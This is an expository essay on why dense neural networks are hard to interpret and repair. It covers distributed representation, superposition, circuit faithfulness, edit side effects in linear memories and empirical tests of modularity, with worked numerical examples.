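# Why dense neural networks are costly to interpret, and whether designed components make failures easier to find and repair

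## Dense networks, components and interfaces

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI systems. One practical reason to study networks this way is to repair them. When a language model gets something wrong, someone has to find what inside the model produces the error, change it, and show that nothing else broke. Software engineers make such repairs easier by building programs from parts with known boundaries. Neural networks usually come out of training without such boundaries, or at least without a record of where they are. Researchers disagree about how much harder this makes repairs, and about whether networks built from designed parts would be easier to fix.

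### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network consists of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that may be positive or negative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry explains, a unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, then adds up the products. It usually passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero, to get its own activation. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed once training ends. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output for an example and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would reduce the error, so nobody decides what any single weight is for.

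In a transformer, the design behind current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. A stack of blocks then works on these vectors. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which passes each position separately through a wide bank of neurons. Neither layer replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the running sum after block *i* as

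r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the attention output, m(i) the MLP output, and r(0) the embedding. This sum is the residual stream. A final step converts it into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a channel that all layers communicate through and that does no processing of its own. A late layer can therefore read what any earlier layer added. Far more neurons use the channel than it has dimensions. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one, as do the neurons in later layers.

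A layer is dense when nearly all its weights are nonzero. A dense layer that takes in 1,000 numbers and feeds 4,000 neurons has four million weights, and every neuron depends on all 1,000 numbers. By contrast, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A fully dense network also uses nearly all its weights on every input. Mixture-of-experts models do not, since they send each token to a few of many subnetworks. Gao and colleagues still class them as dense because almost none of their weights are zero.

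### Distributed representation and superposition

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic account of where a dense network keeps what it knows. The obvious scheme, a local representation, devotes one unit to each thing. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. A pattern that is not active exists nowhere in the network, and the weights only make it possible to recreate it. A given memory has no single location in the weights, because each weight helps to store many patterns.

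Hinton and colleagues regarded this as a strength, largely because it makes generalisation automatic. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training alters the weights leading out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of the same units, so the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, further corrections confine the onion fact to the part of the pattern that distinguishes chimpanzees. Between unrelated items, the many small weight changes mostly cancel out, and whatever doesn't cancel is interference. Generalisation and interference therefore come from the same mechanism. Giving every item a pattern that doesn't overlap with the others (orthogonal patterns) would prevent interference, but it would also prevent this generalisation.

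People also valued tolerance of damage. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network, with 30 units for letters, 20 in the middle and 30 for elements of meaning, to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings. After long training it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words and wiped out none. The network failed 140 of 10,000 tests with a unit missing, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this tolerance graceful degradation, and contrasts it with classical computers, which typically fail catastrophically when they lose circuitry.

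Graceful degradation keeps a network working when units are damaged, but it can also make faults harder to find. If removing a unit barely changes the output, the output reveals little about what the unit was doing. More than half of the errors in this test would also have been correct answers for a different input. When the experimenters added noise to the weights, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%, then recovered during retraining much faster than it had first risen. Retraining had the beneficial side effect of improving words that were left out of it, although only the shared weights connected them with the retrained words. The network had only 80 units and used random meanings, so it was very different from a language model.

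The 1986 chapter suggests that networks would have separate modules for very different kinds of thing, with patterns distributed only within each module. It describes this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale."

Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that the term covers two different strategies, composition and superposition. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs 16 neurons, one per coloured shape. Composition needs eight, one per colour and one per shape, and represents a green square by activating two of them. This code stays readable because one can study "green" and "square" separately. Superposition, at its most extreme, needs only four neurons. It gives each of the 16 coloured shapes its own on-off pattern, so no neuron stands for anything in particular.

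A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In language models, researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. A space with n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more than n features, in directions that partly overlap.

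Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this. Their model squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions and tries to recover it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a learned offset. With five features and two dimensions, the model stored only the two most important features when all five were often present, but stored more than two when each was rarely present.

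A network can represent five features in two dimensions by giving them directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If one feature is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct feature, at 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are present together at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The same steps then remove both real features and leave the absent one. The extra storage is worth these errors if such features hardly ever occur together.

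It is less certain how far this carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalize from their toy models, and Gao and colleagues describe superposition as one hypothesised cause of unreadable neurons. Later work extended the idea from activations to weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat the resulting "interference weights" as a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining the model in general.

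### Components and characterised interfaces

A component is a part of a system that one can examine, change or replace separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why some systems have such parts. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room reach about the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at almost one temperature. Each room behaves nearly independently in the short run and depends only on the other rooms' average temperatures in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

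Simon called such systems nearly decomposable because interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. He thought this property was very rare among all conceivable systems but common among those found in nature. He also suggested that complex systems without it may to a considerable extent escape our understanding, which could make the world look more orderly than it is. Following such systems would take more memory and calculation than we have.

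Software engineers can choose how to divide a program into parts. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, a 1972 paper by the computer scientist David Parnas, compared two ways of dividing a program that produces an alphabetical index. The usual way gave each processing step its own module, with one each for reading, rearranging, sorting and printing the lines. Every module then depended on how the lines were stored in memory, so changing the storage format meant rewriting all of them. Parnas proposed that each module should instead hide one design decision that was likely to change. Only one module would depend on the storage format, and the others would access the text through a few functions it provided. This approach is called information hiding, and what a module makes available to the others is its interface.

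An interface is *characterised* when engineers know, and have tested, what passes across it and what each side may rely on. For example, a small program might calculate postage in four steps. A reader takes the weight and unit from an order form, a converter turns the weight into kilograms, a pricer charges €2 per kilogram, and a printer prints the bill. A customer sends a 10-pound parcel, about 4.5 kilograms, and is billed €20 instead of about €9. The engineer first checks the middle boundary, between converter and pricer. The value there is 10 when it should be about 4.5, so the error occurred earlier. At the boundary between reader and converter the value is "10, lb", which is correct. The fault must therefore be in the converter, and the engineer finds that its code checks for "lbs" and treats anything else as kilograms.

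The engineer could locate the fault in two readings only because somebody had written down what each boundary should carry. If nobody had specified whether the unit code was "lb" or "lbs", the engineer would have seen the same mismatch but couldn't have told whether the reader or the converter was at fault. After the fix, the engineer runs the converter's tests. If it now handles pounds correctly and still gives the old answers for kilograms, the pricer and printer need no new tests, provided that they get information from the converter only through that boundary. If the printer also shared a hidden variable with the converter, the fix could still affect the printer, and passing the converter's tests would not be enough.

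A transformer also has boundaries in a limited sense, because anyone with access to the model can read the residual stream after any block. But the reading is a list of several thousand numbers, and there is no specification of what those numbers should be.

### Ablation, circuits and faithfulness

Without a specification, researchers mostly find out what a part does by interfering with it. In ablation, they switch the part off to see what depends on it. The simplest version sets the part's activation to zero, which may put the network in a state it never enters in normal use. Two other versions are mean ablation, which substitutes the part's average activation over some body of text, and patching, which substitutes its activation on a different input.

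A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections said to carry out one behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) draws the graph coarsely, with whole attention heads and MLP layers as its nodes and edges that carry one component's output to another's input. Arora and colleagues go down to single neurons. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. One of their tasks is to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is", and the measure m is the gap between the two logits. They then compute

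faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(all ablated)) / (m(whole model) − m(all ablated))

and a companion score, completeness, which has the same form but ablates the circuit and leaves the rest running. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. (The name is unfortunate, since low is good.) Say the whole model favours "are" by 4 points and the fully ablated model by none. A circuit that gives 3.8 on its own scores 0.95 for faithfulness. If the rest of the model still gives 2 without it, completeness is 0.5, and half of the behaviour has another source. On four sentence templates in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 MLP neurons that came close to perfect on both scores.

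A circuit can score high on faithfulness without being necessary for the behaviour. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95 or more, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the right word to a fifth or less for only 11. For some prompts much of that probability remained, which suggests redundant pathways. In such cases, repairing only the circuit might leave the old behaviour in place.

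Faithfulness in the wider sense is how well an explanation describes what the model does, beyond reproducing its output. The faithfulness score is evidence of this, but it depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that go into an ablation method, including the size of the parts ablated, the value that replaces them and the token positions affected. No two of the earlier studies it compares made the same six choices. A score of 0.95 under one method is therefore not comparable with 0.95 under another.

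### Search cost, change cost and checking cost

The postage repair had three stages, each requiring a different kind of effort. *Search effort* goes into locating the fault, which took two readings. *Change effort* goes into altering what causes the fault, which was a single line of code. *Checking effort* goes into showing that the repair broke nothing else, which meant running the converter's own tests.

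Simon uses the example of a safe to show how much faster a search can be when each part can be tested separately. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and opening it by trial and error takes, on average, fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the dials can be set one at a time, which takes about 500 attempts.

It is easy to underestimate the work of checking a repair, because the repair looks finished once the wrong answer is gone. If the boundaries between components are known and hold, the check can stop at them. Otherwise it has to cover the behaviour of the whole system, and nobody has a complete list of what a language model does.

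Reducing one of the three kinds of effort may not reduce the others. Splitting the postage program into 40 components in a row makes each one trivial to test, but it raises the number of boundaries to specify from three to 39, and a fault may lie in the interface between two components even when both pass their own tests. Whether a design makes repair easier depends on all three kinds of effort, measured for the same fault.

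## Why spread-out knowledge should make every repair harder

One argument holds that dense networks must be expensive to repair, whatever tools the repairer has. It starts from distributed representation and ends with all three kinds of effort. Written out, it runs:

1. A dense network spreads what it knows evenly over weights that many items share.
2. Changing a weight therefore affects everything stored in it.
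3. So nobody can study or repair one part of the network alone.
4. So search, change and checking effort all grow with the size of the whole network.

If this argument is right, we don't need to try repairing any dense network to know that its spread-out knowledge makes repair harder. That is a strong conclusion to draw only from how the knowledge is stored.

### A network that judges sentences about animals

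The classic argument that knowledge can be spread out rather than stored as separate items comes from philosophy. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked whether beliefs exist; they did not discuss repairs. Everyday psychology treats a belief as a separate item, which a person can gain or lose on its own and which either plays a part in a given decision or doesn't. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They argued that if the mind is a distributed network of a certain kind, it contains no such items, but they took no position on whether the mind is such a network.

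In a semantic network, an older type of memory model, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" and leave everything else unchanged, or see that a search finished without activating that node.

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. Ten of the training sentences were true ("Fish have gills") and six were false ("Cats have fins"). Training stopped once the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised, giving the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

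No part of Network A represents only "Dogs have fur". Every answer depends on many of the same 68 connection weights, and each weight affects the answers for many sentences. The philosophers then trained a Network B on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Adding that sentence to a semantic network would have meant adding one node and its links. Networks A and B instead differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the new sentence. The paper also quotes a claim about search effort from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who wrote that failures of such a system "cannot in general be localized to any particular state or state component".

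The comparison of Network A with Network B is weaker evidence than it seems. Training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained separately on the same 16 sentences can also differ in nearly every weight. Only editing Network A would show how much of it has to change before it accepts that fish have eggs. Also, with four hidden units for 16 sentences, some sentences had to share units.

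Ramsey and colleagues saw the main gap in their argument. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, making it hard to locate by inspecting the memory, but someone who knows the system well enough can still erase only that sentence. The philosophers conceded that a network might have a covert encoding of this sort, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They left it to their critics to show that one was likely. That is reasonable in a dispute about minds, but an engineer with a faulty model can look for the encoding, and researchers now have ways to measure how separable a trained network's parts are.

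### Can one item matter if all items share the same weights?

Several critics challenged the inference that beliefs sharing the same weights also act together. The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test that does not require beliefs to be stored separately in the brain. Under this test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur, so only the first belief counts as a cause. Stich sets out and disputes this test in *Do True Believers Exist?*

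Ablation applies the same test to the parts of a network, so it shares the weakness that Stich found. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel where the butler claims to have slept is closed for the season, and that the train the butler claims to have taken is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying, and only the belief about the train led him to this conclusion. Without that belief, he might have remembered the hotel and concluded the same thing, and the test would wrongly indicate that the train belief played no part. Ablation can give the same false result in a language model with redundant pathways, because when one pathway is removed, another can produce the same output.

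For a repairer, this is more a nuisance than a refutation. Removing both beliefs at once would show that either is enough, and the repairer has to deal with everything that could produce the wrong conclusion, not just what produced it this time. But testing combinations takes longer, since twenty suspect beliefs make 190 pairs.

Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, argues more radically that to say someone believes something is to comment on a whole body of skills and knowledge, and that the facts that make the comment true need not sit in any particular subsystem. This may defend the idea that people have beliefs, but it doesn't help with repairs, because if a wrong belief is a fact about the entire system, a search for it can't end at any one part. Clark also cites evidence that is more useful for repairs. Damage to isolated areas of the brain often leaves people with isolated and very curious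 deficits, and familiar abilities such as recognising faces turn out to be made of separable parts. A system can evidently have parts that don't match any of the categories its repairer starts with.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, identified a gap in the argument of Ramsey and colleagues. They infer that if no separate structure stands for a proposition, the representation of that proposition plays no causal role. That follows only if a representation must be a separate structure to have effects, and they never argue for this. Egan compares such a representation to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. The complex of chemical structures that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemical theory, yet geneticists are right to say that the gene causes the disease.

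Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a working counterexample to the idea that when the units and connections encoding one item are causally active, every other item encoded in them must be active too. Egan describes their model as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though it is realised in a distributed way. A defender of the original argument can reply that a representation that can be removed cleanly was never truly distributed, but this changes the meaning of "distributed" to include "inseparable". Somebody would still have to show that a given trained network is distributed in that sense, and the fact that it has shared weights isn't enough to show this.

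Besides sharing weights, a network may represent the same thing differently in different contexts, which also makes repair harder. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, describes a network of Smolensky's that has no single representation of coffee, because each one depends partly on the scenario in which the coffee appears. In a next-word predictor built by Jeffrey Elman, every occurrence of a word has its own internal representation. Someone who corrects how such a network handles coffee in one scenario can't assume that the correction will work in others.

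### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion from maintaining commercial systems at Google. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, they call it the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input changes, the weights on all the other inputs may change once the model adapts. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing the learning settings or the selection of data.

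The slogan describes what happens when engineers change what goes into training and training then readjusts the weights. It does not cover how far the effects spread when someone edits a few weights in a finished network, so it differs from the second premise, although the two sound alike.

The Google engineers do show that a repair can fail for reasons unrelated to shared weights. In one of their cases, a model has adapted to a calibration error in an input signal. For example, if a thermometer reads two degrees high and the model has learned to subtract two, fixing the thermometer leaves the model working with temperatures two degrees too low. The thermometer passes the model only one number, which anyone can read, but the repair still causes an error because the model relied on a property of that number that nobody had written down.

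One remedy Sculley and colleagues consider is to isolate models, each with its own weights, and combine their outputs in an ensemble. This works well where a problem divides naturally. In many other cases, ensembles do well because their members make different mistakes, so the members still depend on one another. For example, suppose three models that share no weights vote on 100 yes-or-no questions. Each gets ten wrong, and no two fail on the same question, so the majority is always right. If the first model is retrained and gets only six wrong, but the second model also gets those six wrong, the first model improves from 90 correct answers to 94 while the ensemble falls from 100 to 94.

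A similar problem is the correction cascade, in which engineers train a second model to correct the output of a first. Improving the first model can then make the whole system worse, because the second still corrects for errors that are gone. The Google engineers also recommend coping with entanglement by monitoring changes in predictions separately for different slices of the data. This makes side effects easier to notice but doesn't prevent them.

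### How far an edit spreads in a linear memory

According to the second premise, a change to shared weights affects everything stored in them. The size of this effect can be calculated exactly for a linear memory, the simplest network that stores many items in the same weights. A linear memory is a single matrix of weights, W. Each fact has a key, a vector that represents the question, and the memory's answer to key *k* is W*k*. The pattern of activity that "Dogs have fur" produces in Network A's hidden units could serve as such a key. Ramsey and colleagues denied that these patterns could be beliefs, because beliefs last and a pattern disappears with the next input. This hardly matters for repairs, since an engineer can reproduce the pattern by entering the sentence again.

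Let every key have length 1. To shift the answer for key *k* by a vector *d*, add the matrix *dk*ᵀ to W, which is the smallest change to the weights that has this effect:

(W + *dk*ᵀ)*k* = W*k* + *d*(*k*ᵀ*k*) = W*k* + *d*

The last step holds because *k*ᵀ*k* = 1. For any other key *j*, the same edit gives

(W + *dk*ᵀ)*j* = W*j* + *d*(*k*ᵀ*j*)

For vectors of length 1, *k*ᵀ*j* is the cosine of the angle between them, so the other answer moves by the size of the edit times that cosine. It moves by the full edit if the two keys coincide, and not at all if they are at right angles.

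If a memory stores 10,000 facts with random keys in 1,000 dimensions, the keys have to overlap because there are more facts than dimensions. This is called superposition. The cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions is zero on average, but its size is typically about 1/√*n*, which here is 0.03. An edit of size 1 therefore moves each of the other 9,999 answers by about 0.03. The squared movements add up to about 9,999 × 1/1,000, or 10.

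Now suppose we split the memory into ten blocks, each with 1,000 facts and its own 100 dimensions. Keys in different blocks share no dimensions, so their cosine is exactly zero, and an edit doesn't change the 9,000 answers in the other nine blocks. Within the edited block, the other 999 answers move by about 1/√100, or 0.1. The squares of these changes sum to 999 × 1/100, again about 10.

| After one edit of size 1 | One memory | Ten blocks |
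|---|---|---|
| Other answers that move | 9,999 | 999 |
| Typical movement | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Sum of squared movements | 10 | 10 |
| Answers that move by more than 0.02 | about 5,300 | about 840 |
| Answers that move by more than 0.2 | practically none | about 45 |

Splitting the memory into blocks confines the damage but doesn't reduce it. Whether this helps depends on how far an answer can shift before it is wrong. If the limit is 0.02, the blocks prevent thousands of errors. If the limit is 0.2, they cause about 45 errors that the single memory would have avoided by spreading the disturbance thinly, an effect known as graceful degradation.

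The block design's dependable advantage is that there is less to test after an edit. The engineer has 999 other answers to check instead of 9,999, provided that the keys in different blocks have nothing in common. Even this advantage disappears if engineers make many repairs before testing. After 100 edits spread evenly over the facts, a typical answer has moved by about 0.3 in either design, and every block needs testing.

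Engineers can also shield chosen answers from an edit by making it at right angles to those answers' keys. In the single memory, completely shielding 500 answers raises the typical movement of the remaining 9,499 from about 0.03 to about 0.045 and nearly doubles the total squared disturbance. With 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, engineers cannot shield all the other answers.

So the second premise is true of this memory, but much less follows from it than the argument needs. The edit changes nearly every weight in the matrix, and each weight is used for all 10,000 facts, yet a typical answer moves by only 3% of the size of the edit. Computing the change also takes the same work whether the memory holds ten facts or 10,000, although the work of checking it grows with the number of facts.

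A language model is harder to predict than this. Its layers contain thresholds, which can erase a small disturbance or turn it into a large one in later layers, and nobody has a list of its keys from which to compute the cosines. Researchers therefore have to measure how far edits to real language models spread.

### Counting the possible parts

There is a separate argument for high search effort that relies on the number of connections. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, consider a small dense network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output. It has

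4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336

connections. Any subset of these is a candidate for a meaningful part, or subgraph, so there are 2³³⁶ candidates, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹. Even if some of them do something intelligible on their own, the three computer scientists conclude, finding them is intractable. In a sparse network, a neuron that connects to only three of the 16 neurons in the next layer already suggests where a part might begin. In a dense one every neuron connects to all 16, and the wiring gives no hint.

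The number is correct but proves little, because nobody looks for a part by listing all the subsets. An engineer can remove the connection that matters least to the behaviour in question, then the next, until the behaviour fails. Even if every remaining connection has to be tested again at each step, that comes to at most 336 + 335 + … + 1 = 56,616 tests. The clicks of Simon's defective safe shorten a search in the same way. Counting subsets would also make small systems seem impossible to search. A sparse network with only 50 connections has about 10¹⁵ subgraphs, which is still far too many to inspect. A 50-line computer program has about as many subsets of lines, yet programmers find bugs in programs of that length.

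The stronger half of Merry and colleagues' case is that guided search needs hints, meaning partial tests that give partial information, and a dense network may not provide them. If two pathways each suffice for a behaviour, removing a connection from either one changes nothing, and a step-by-step search may throw out one pathway and report the other as the whole mechanism. This is the same as Clouseau's problem. It is a reason to expect that some searches will be misled, but not that all of them must take 10¹⁰¹ steps.

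The three also offer only a sufficient condition for calling a model explainable. They say explicitly that models which fail it may still be explainable, so they don't claim to prove that dense networks are beyond explanation. One of their examples even suggests that being able to see a model's parts isn't enough to explain it. A regression with 10,000 inputs has 10,000 coefficients, and anyone can read each one separately. But unless the inputs fall into meaningful groups, the only explanation of the whole model is that it adds up 10,000 contributions, from which most people learn nothing.

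### Even spreading and inseparable functions

One of the argument's two weakest points is its assumption that knowledge is spread evenly. Ramsey and colleagues claimed that information in their networks was widely distributed, but it could still be distributed very unevenly. A behaviour may involve every weight in a network to some degree and still depend mostly on a few. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons in a dense model with eight billion weights, which is hard to reconcile with even spreading, at least for the behaviours they tested.

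Unevenness also changes the arithmetic of the linear memory. Suppose that 100 of the other 9,999 facts concern the same subject as the edited one, and that their keys have a cosine of 0.5 with its key, while the rest remain random. Those 100 answers each move by 0.5 and contribute 25 to the sum of squares. The other 9,899 contribute about 10. The total of 35 is much worse than with even spreading, but an engineer who tests only the 100 related answers covers about 70% of it. An evenly spread disturbance changes each answer only slightly, but it gives the engineer no clue about which answers to test. Some of the movement in related answers may also be welcome, since it is how a lesson about chimpanzees carries over to gorillas.

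The other weak place is the step from shared units to inseparable functions. Two weights are enough to show the problem. Let a memory have the weights (5, 2), and let fact X have the key (1, 1) and fact Y the key (1, −1). The answer for X is 5 + 2 = 7, and the answer for Y is 5 − 2 = 3. Both facts use both weights. Raising the first weight by 1 gives 8 and 4, so both answers change, just as the argument predicts. Raising both weights by 1 gives (6, 3), and the answers are 9 and 3. Every weight has changed, X has a new answer, and Y has not moved at all. (These keys are longer than 1, which is why X moves by 2.)

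The argument, then, shows only that single weights are the wrong things to repair. The functions in this memory can be separated along combinations of weights, which an engineer who edited one weight at a time would never notice. Repair still isn't easy, because the engineer has to find the right combination, and most keys in an overfull memory are not exactly at right angles. But counting shared weights can't reveal how separable the functions are, because that depends on the directions that training has produced.

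Training might even produce interfaces between specialised parts of a network, according to one conjecture. If one part depends on another's results, it can use them only if the same signal means the same thing on different occasions, so training should favour a stable format. If a third part later needs the same information, learning the existing format should be easier than developing a new one. An engineer who decoded the format could then read everything the network encodes in it, and edits made there should have fewer side effects than edits to arbitrary weights.

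The conjecture assumes that specialised parts exist, but working software doesn't always have them. MySQL, a widely used database, contains a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs in almost every query. It became this way over two decades of optimisation, because the easiest improvement was usually to reuse an existing variable. Training may likewise reuse any neuron that happens to carry useful information. Even a stable format would only begin to characterise an interface, since the engineer would still have to find out what it carries and which other parts of the network read it.

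## Checking whether a trained network has separable parts

Two functions can share every weight and still be separable, so we have to test whether a particular network has separable parts. The tests differ in what they count as a part. The strictest tests require a part to be a set of whole neurons or whole weights. Looser tests allow a part to be a combination of neurons. Some of these require the parts to be at right angles to one another, and the loosest allow almost any angle. A looser test is easier to pass, but the parts it finds are harder to use because an engineer needs the right combination of neurons to reach them.

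### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists treat two functions as separable if damage to one brain region impairs the first function and spares the second, and damage to another region does the reverse. This pattern is called a double dissociation. Both halves are necessary. If an injury impairs arithmetic but not reading, the reason may be that arithmetic is harder and suffers first from any injury. A second patient who can calculate but not read rules out this explanation.

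Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this standard into a score for artificial networks. They ablate the part assigned to each function and record how far accuracy falls on both. That gives two intended drops and two unintended ones, and

index = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

with negative results set to zero. In one experiment, networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, along with a signal for which of the two to judge. Accuracy was 87.2% on each. Ablating the motion part reduced motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Ablating the colour part reduced colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Its nominal maximum is 1, but guessing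 already gives 50% on this task, which leaves room for a drop of only about 37 points. A score of 0.28 is therefore high here.

The index covers only the two functions being tested. Ablating the motion part could ruin a third ability without lowering the score, so a double dissociation reduces checking only for that pair of functions.

### Whole neurons and whole weights

Early tests, from 2020 and 2021, looked for parts among a network's own units. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) in effect measured Simon's near-decomposability in a network's connections. It treated the neurons as points in a graph, with the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the connections between them, and used an algorithm to divide the graph into 12 clusters. It then calculated the share of each cluster's connection strength that leads outside the cluster, and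 added up the 12 shares. This total, called the n-cut, would be 0 if no connections ran between clusters. In untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of an average cluster's connection strength led outside it.

Training usually lowered the n-cut. That could happen just because training produces a few large weights, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks. Large image classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Most mid-sized classifiers trained on a smaller collection were not, unless training combined dropout (switching off random neurons) with pruning (deleting small weights).

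A trained network can beat a shuffled network on this test without being very modular. An earlier paper from the same group, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The n-cut also doesn't take into account what the network does. One cluster may serve ten functions, so passing the test gives an engineer no reason to expect that a repair will affect only one of them. Failing the test doesn't show that the functions are inseparable either, since parts made of combinations of neurons may not show up in the wiring.

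Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from the function instead. They froze a trained network and trained a mask, which switches each weight on or off, to preserve performance on one chosen task with as few weights on as possible. The weights left on are the candidate part. Preserved performance alone is weak evidence that the original network relied on this part, since choosing which weights to delete is itself a kind of training. The researchers therefore also inverted the mask, removing only the candidate part, to test whether the network needed it.

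In one experiment, a small network learned to add two separate pairs of numbers (modulo 100), with different input and output units for each pair. Removing the weights for the first pair left accuracy at 20% on that pair and 94% on the second. Removing the weights for the second pair left accuracy at 92% on the first and 21% on the second. The index that Saha and colleagues later introduced would give 0.79 − 0.08 = 0.71 for these figures, a clear double dissociation.

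The network had learned addition in two separate places, although one adder would have been enough, so correcting a fault in one copy would leave the same fault in the other. When Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations used partly separate weights in the middle layers and shared more weights near the input and output. They concluded that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar the operations are. A trained network can therefore have separable parts that are very different from the ones an engineer would have designed.

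The same method found weights that image classifiers needed for only one class. Removing the weights specific to aeroplanes sharply reduced accuracy on aeroplanes but hardly affected the other classes. The network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

### Replacing one class in a classifier

Weights specific to one class suggest that a network could be repaired by replacing the part that handles a faulty class with a better one. Pan and Rajan (2021) tried this with image classifiers in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, having earlier done the same for dense networks. To build the module for one class, they ran training images of that class through the network and removed every neuron that never became active. The resulting module would recognise its class in any image, so they also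 ran a similar number of images from other classes and restored some of the neurons needed for those. They then merged the outputs for all other classes into a single "something else" output, and classified images by a vote among the modules.

Across nine combinations of network and data set, reassembling the modules lowered accuracy by 1.77 percentage points on average and 6.7 in the worst case. Replacing modules lowered accuracy by 0.5% on average. But each module overlapped with the original network by 63% on average, so ten modules together are roughly as large as six of the original networks. Pan and Rajan made the parts independent largely by copying what the classes had shared.

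Pan and Rajan's motivating example is Google's photo app, which labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google responded by suppressing that label and several related ones. Pan and Rajan suggest replacing the gorilla module with one from a model that doesn't make the error, though such a model may not be available. The replacement would leave the other modules' weights untouched, but it could still cause errors on other labels, because the modules vote on the answer and an overconfident new module can outvote the right one. This problem appeared when modules from different data sets were combined. Accuracy fell by 7.6%, because a module trained to tell one letter from other letters has not learned to reject digits.

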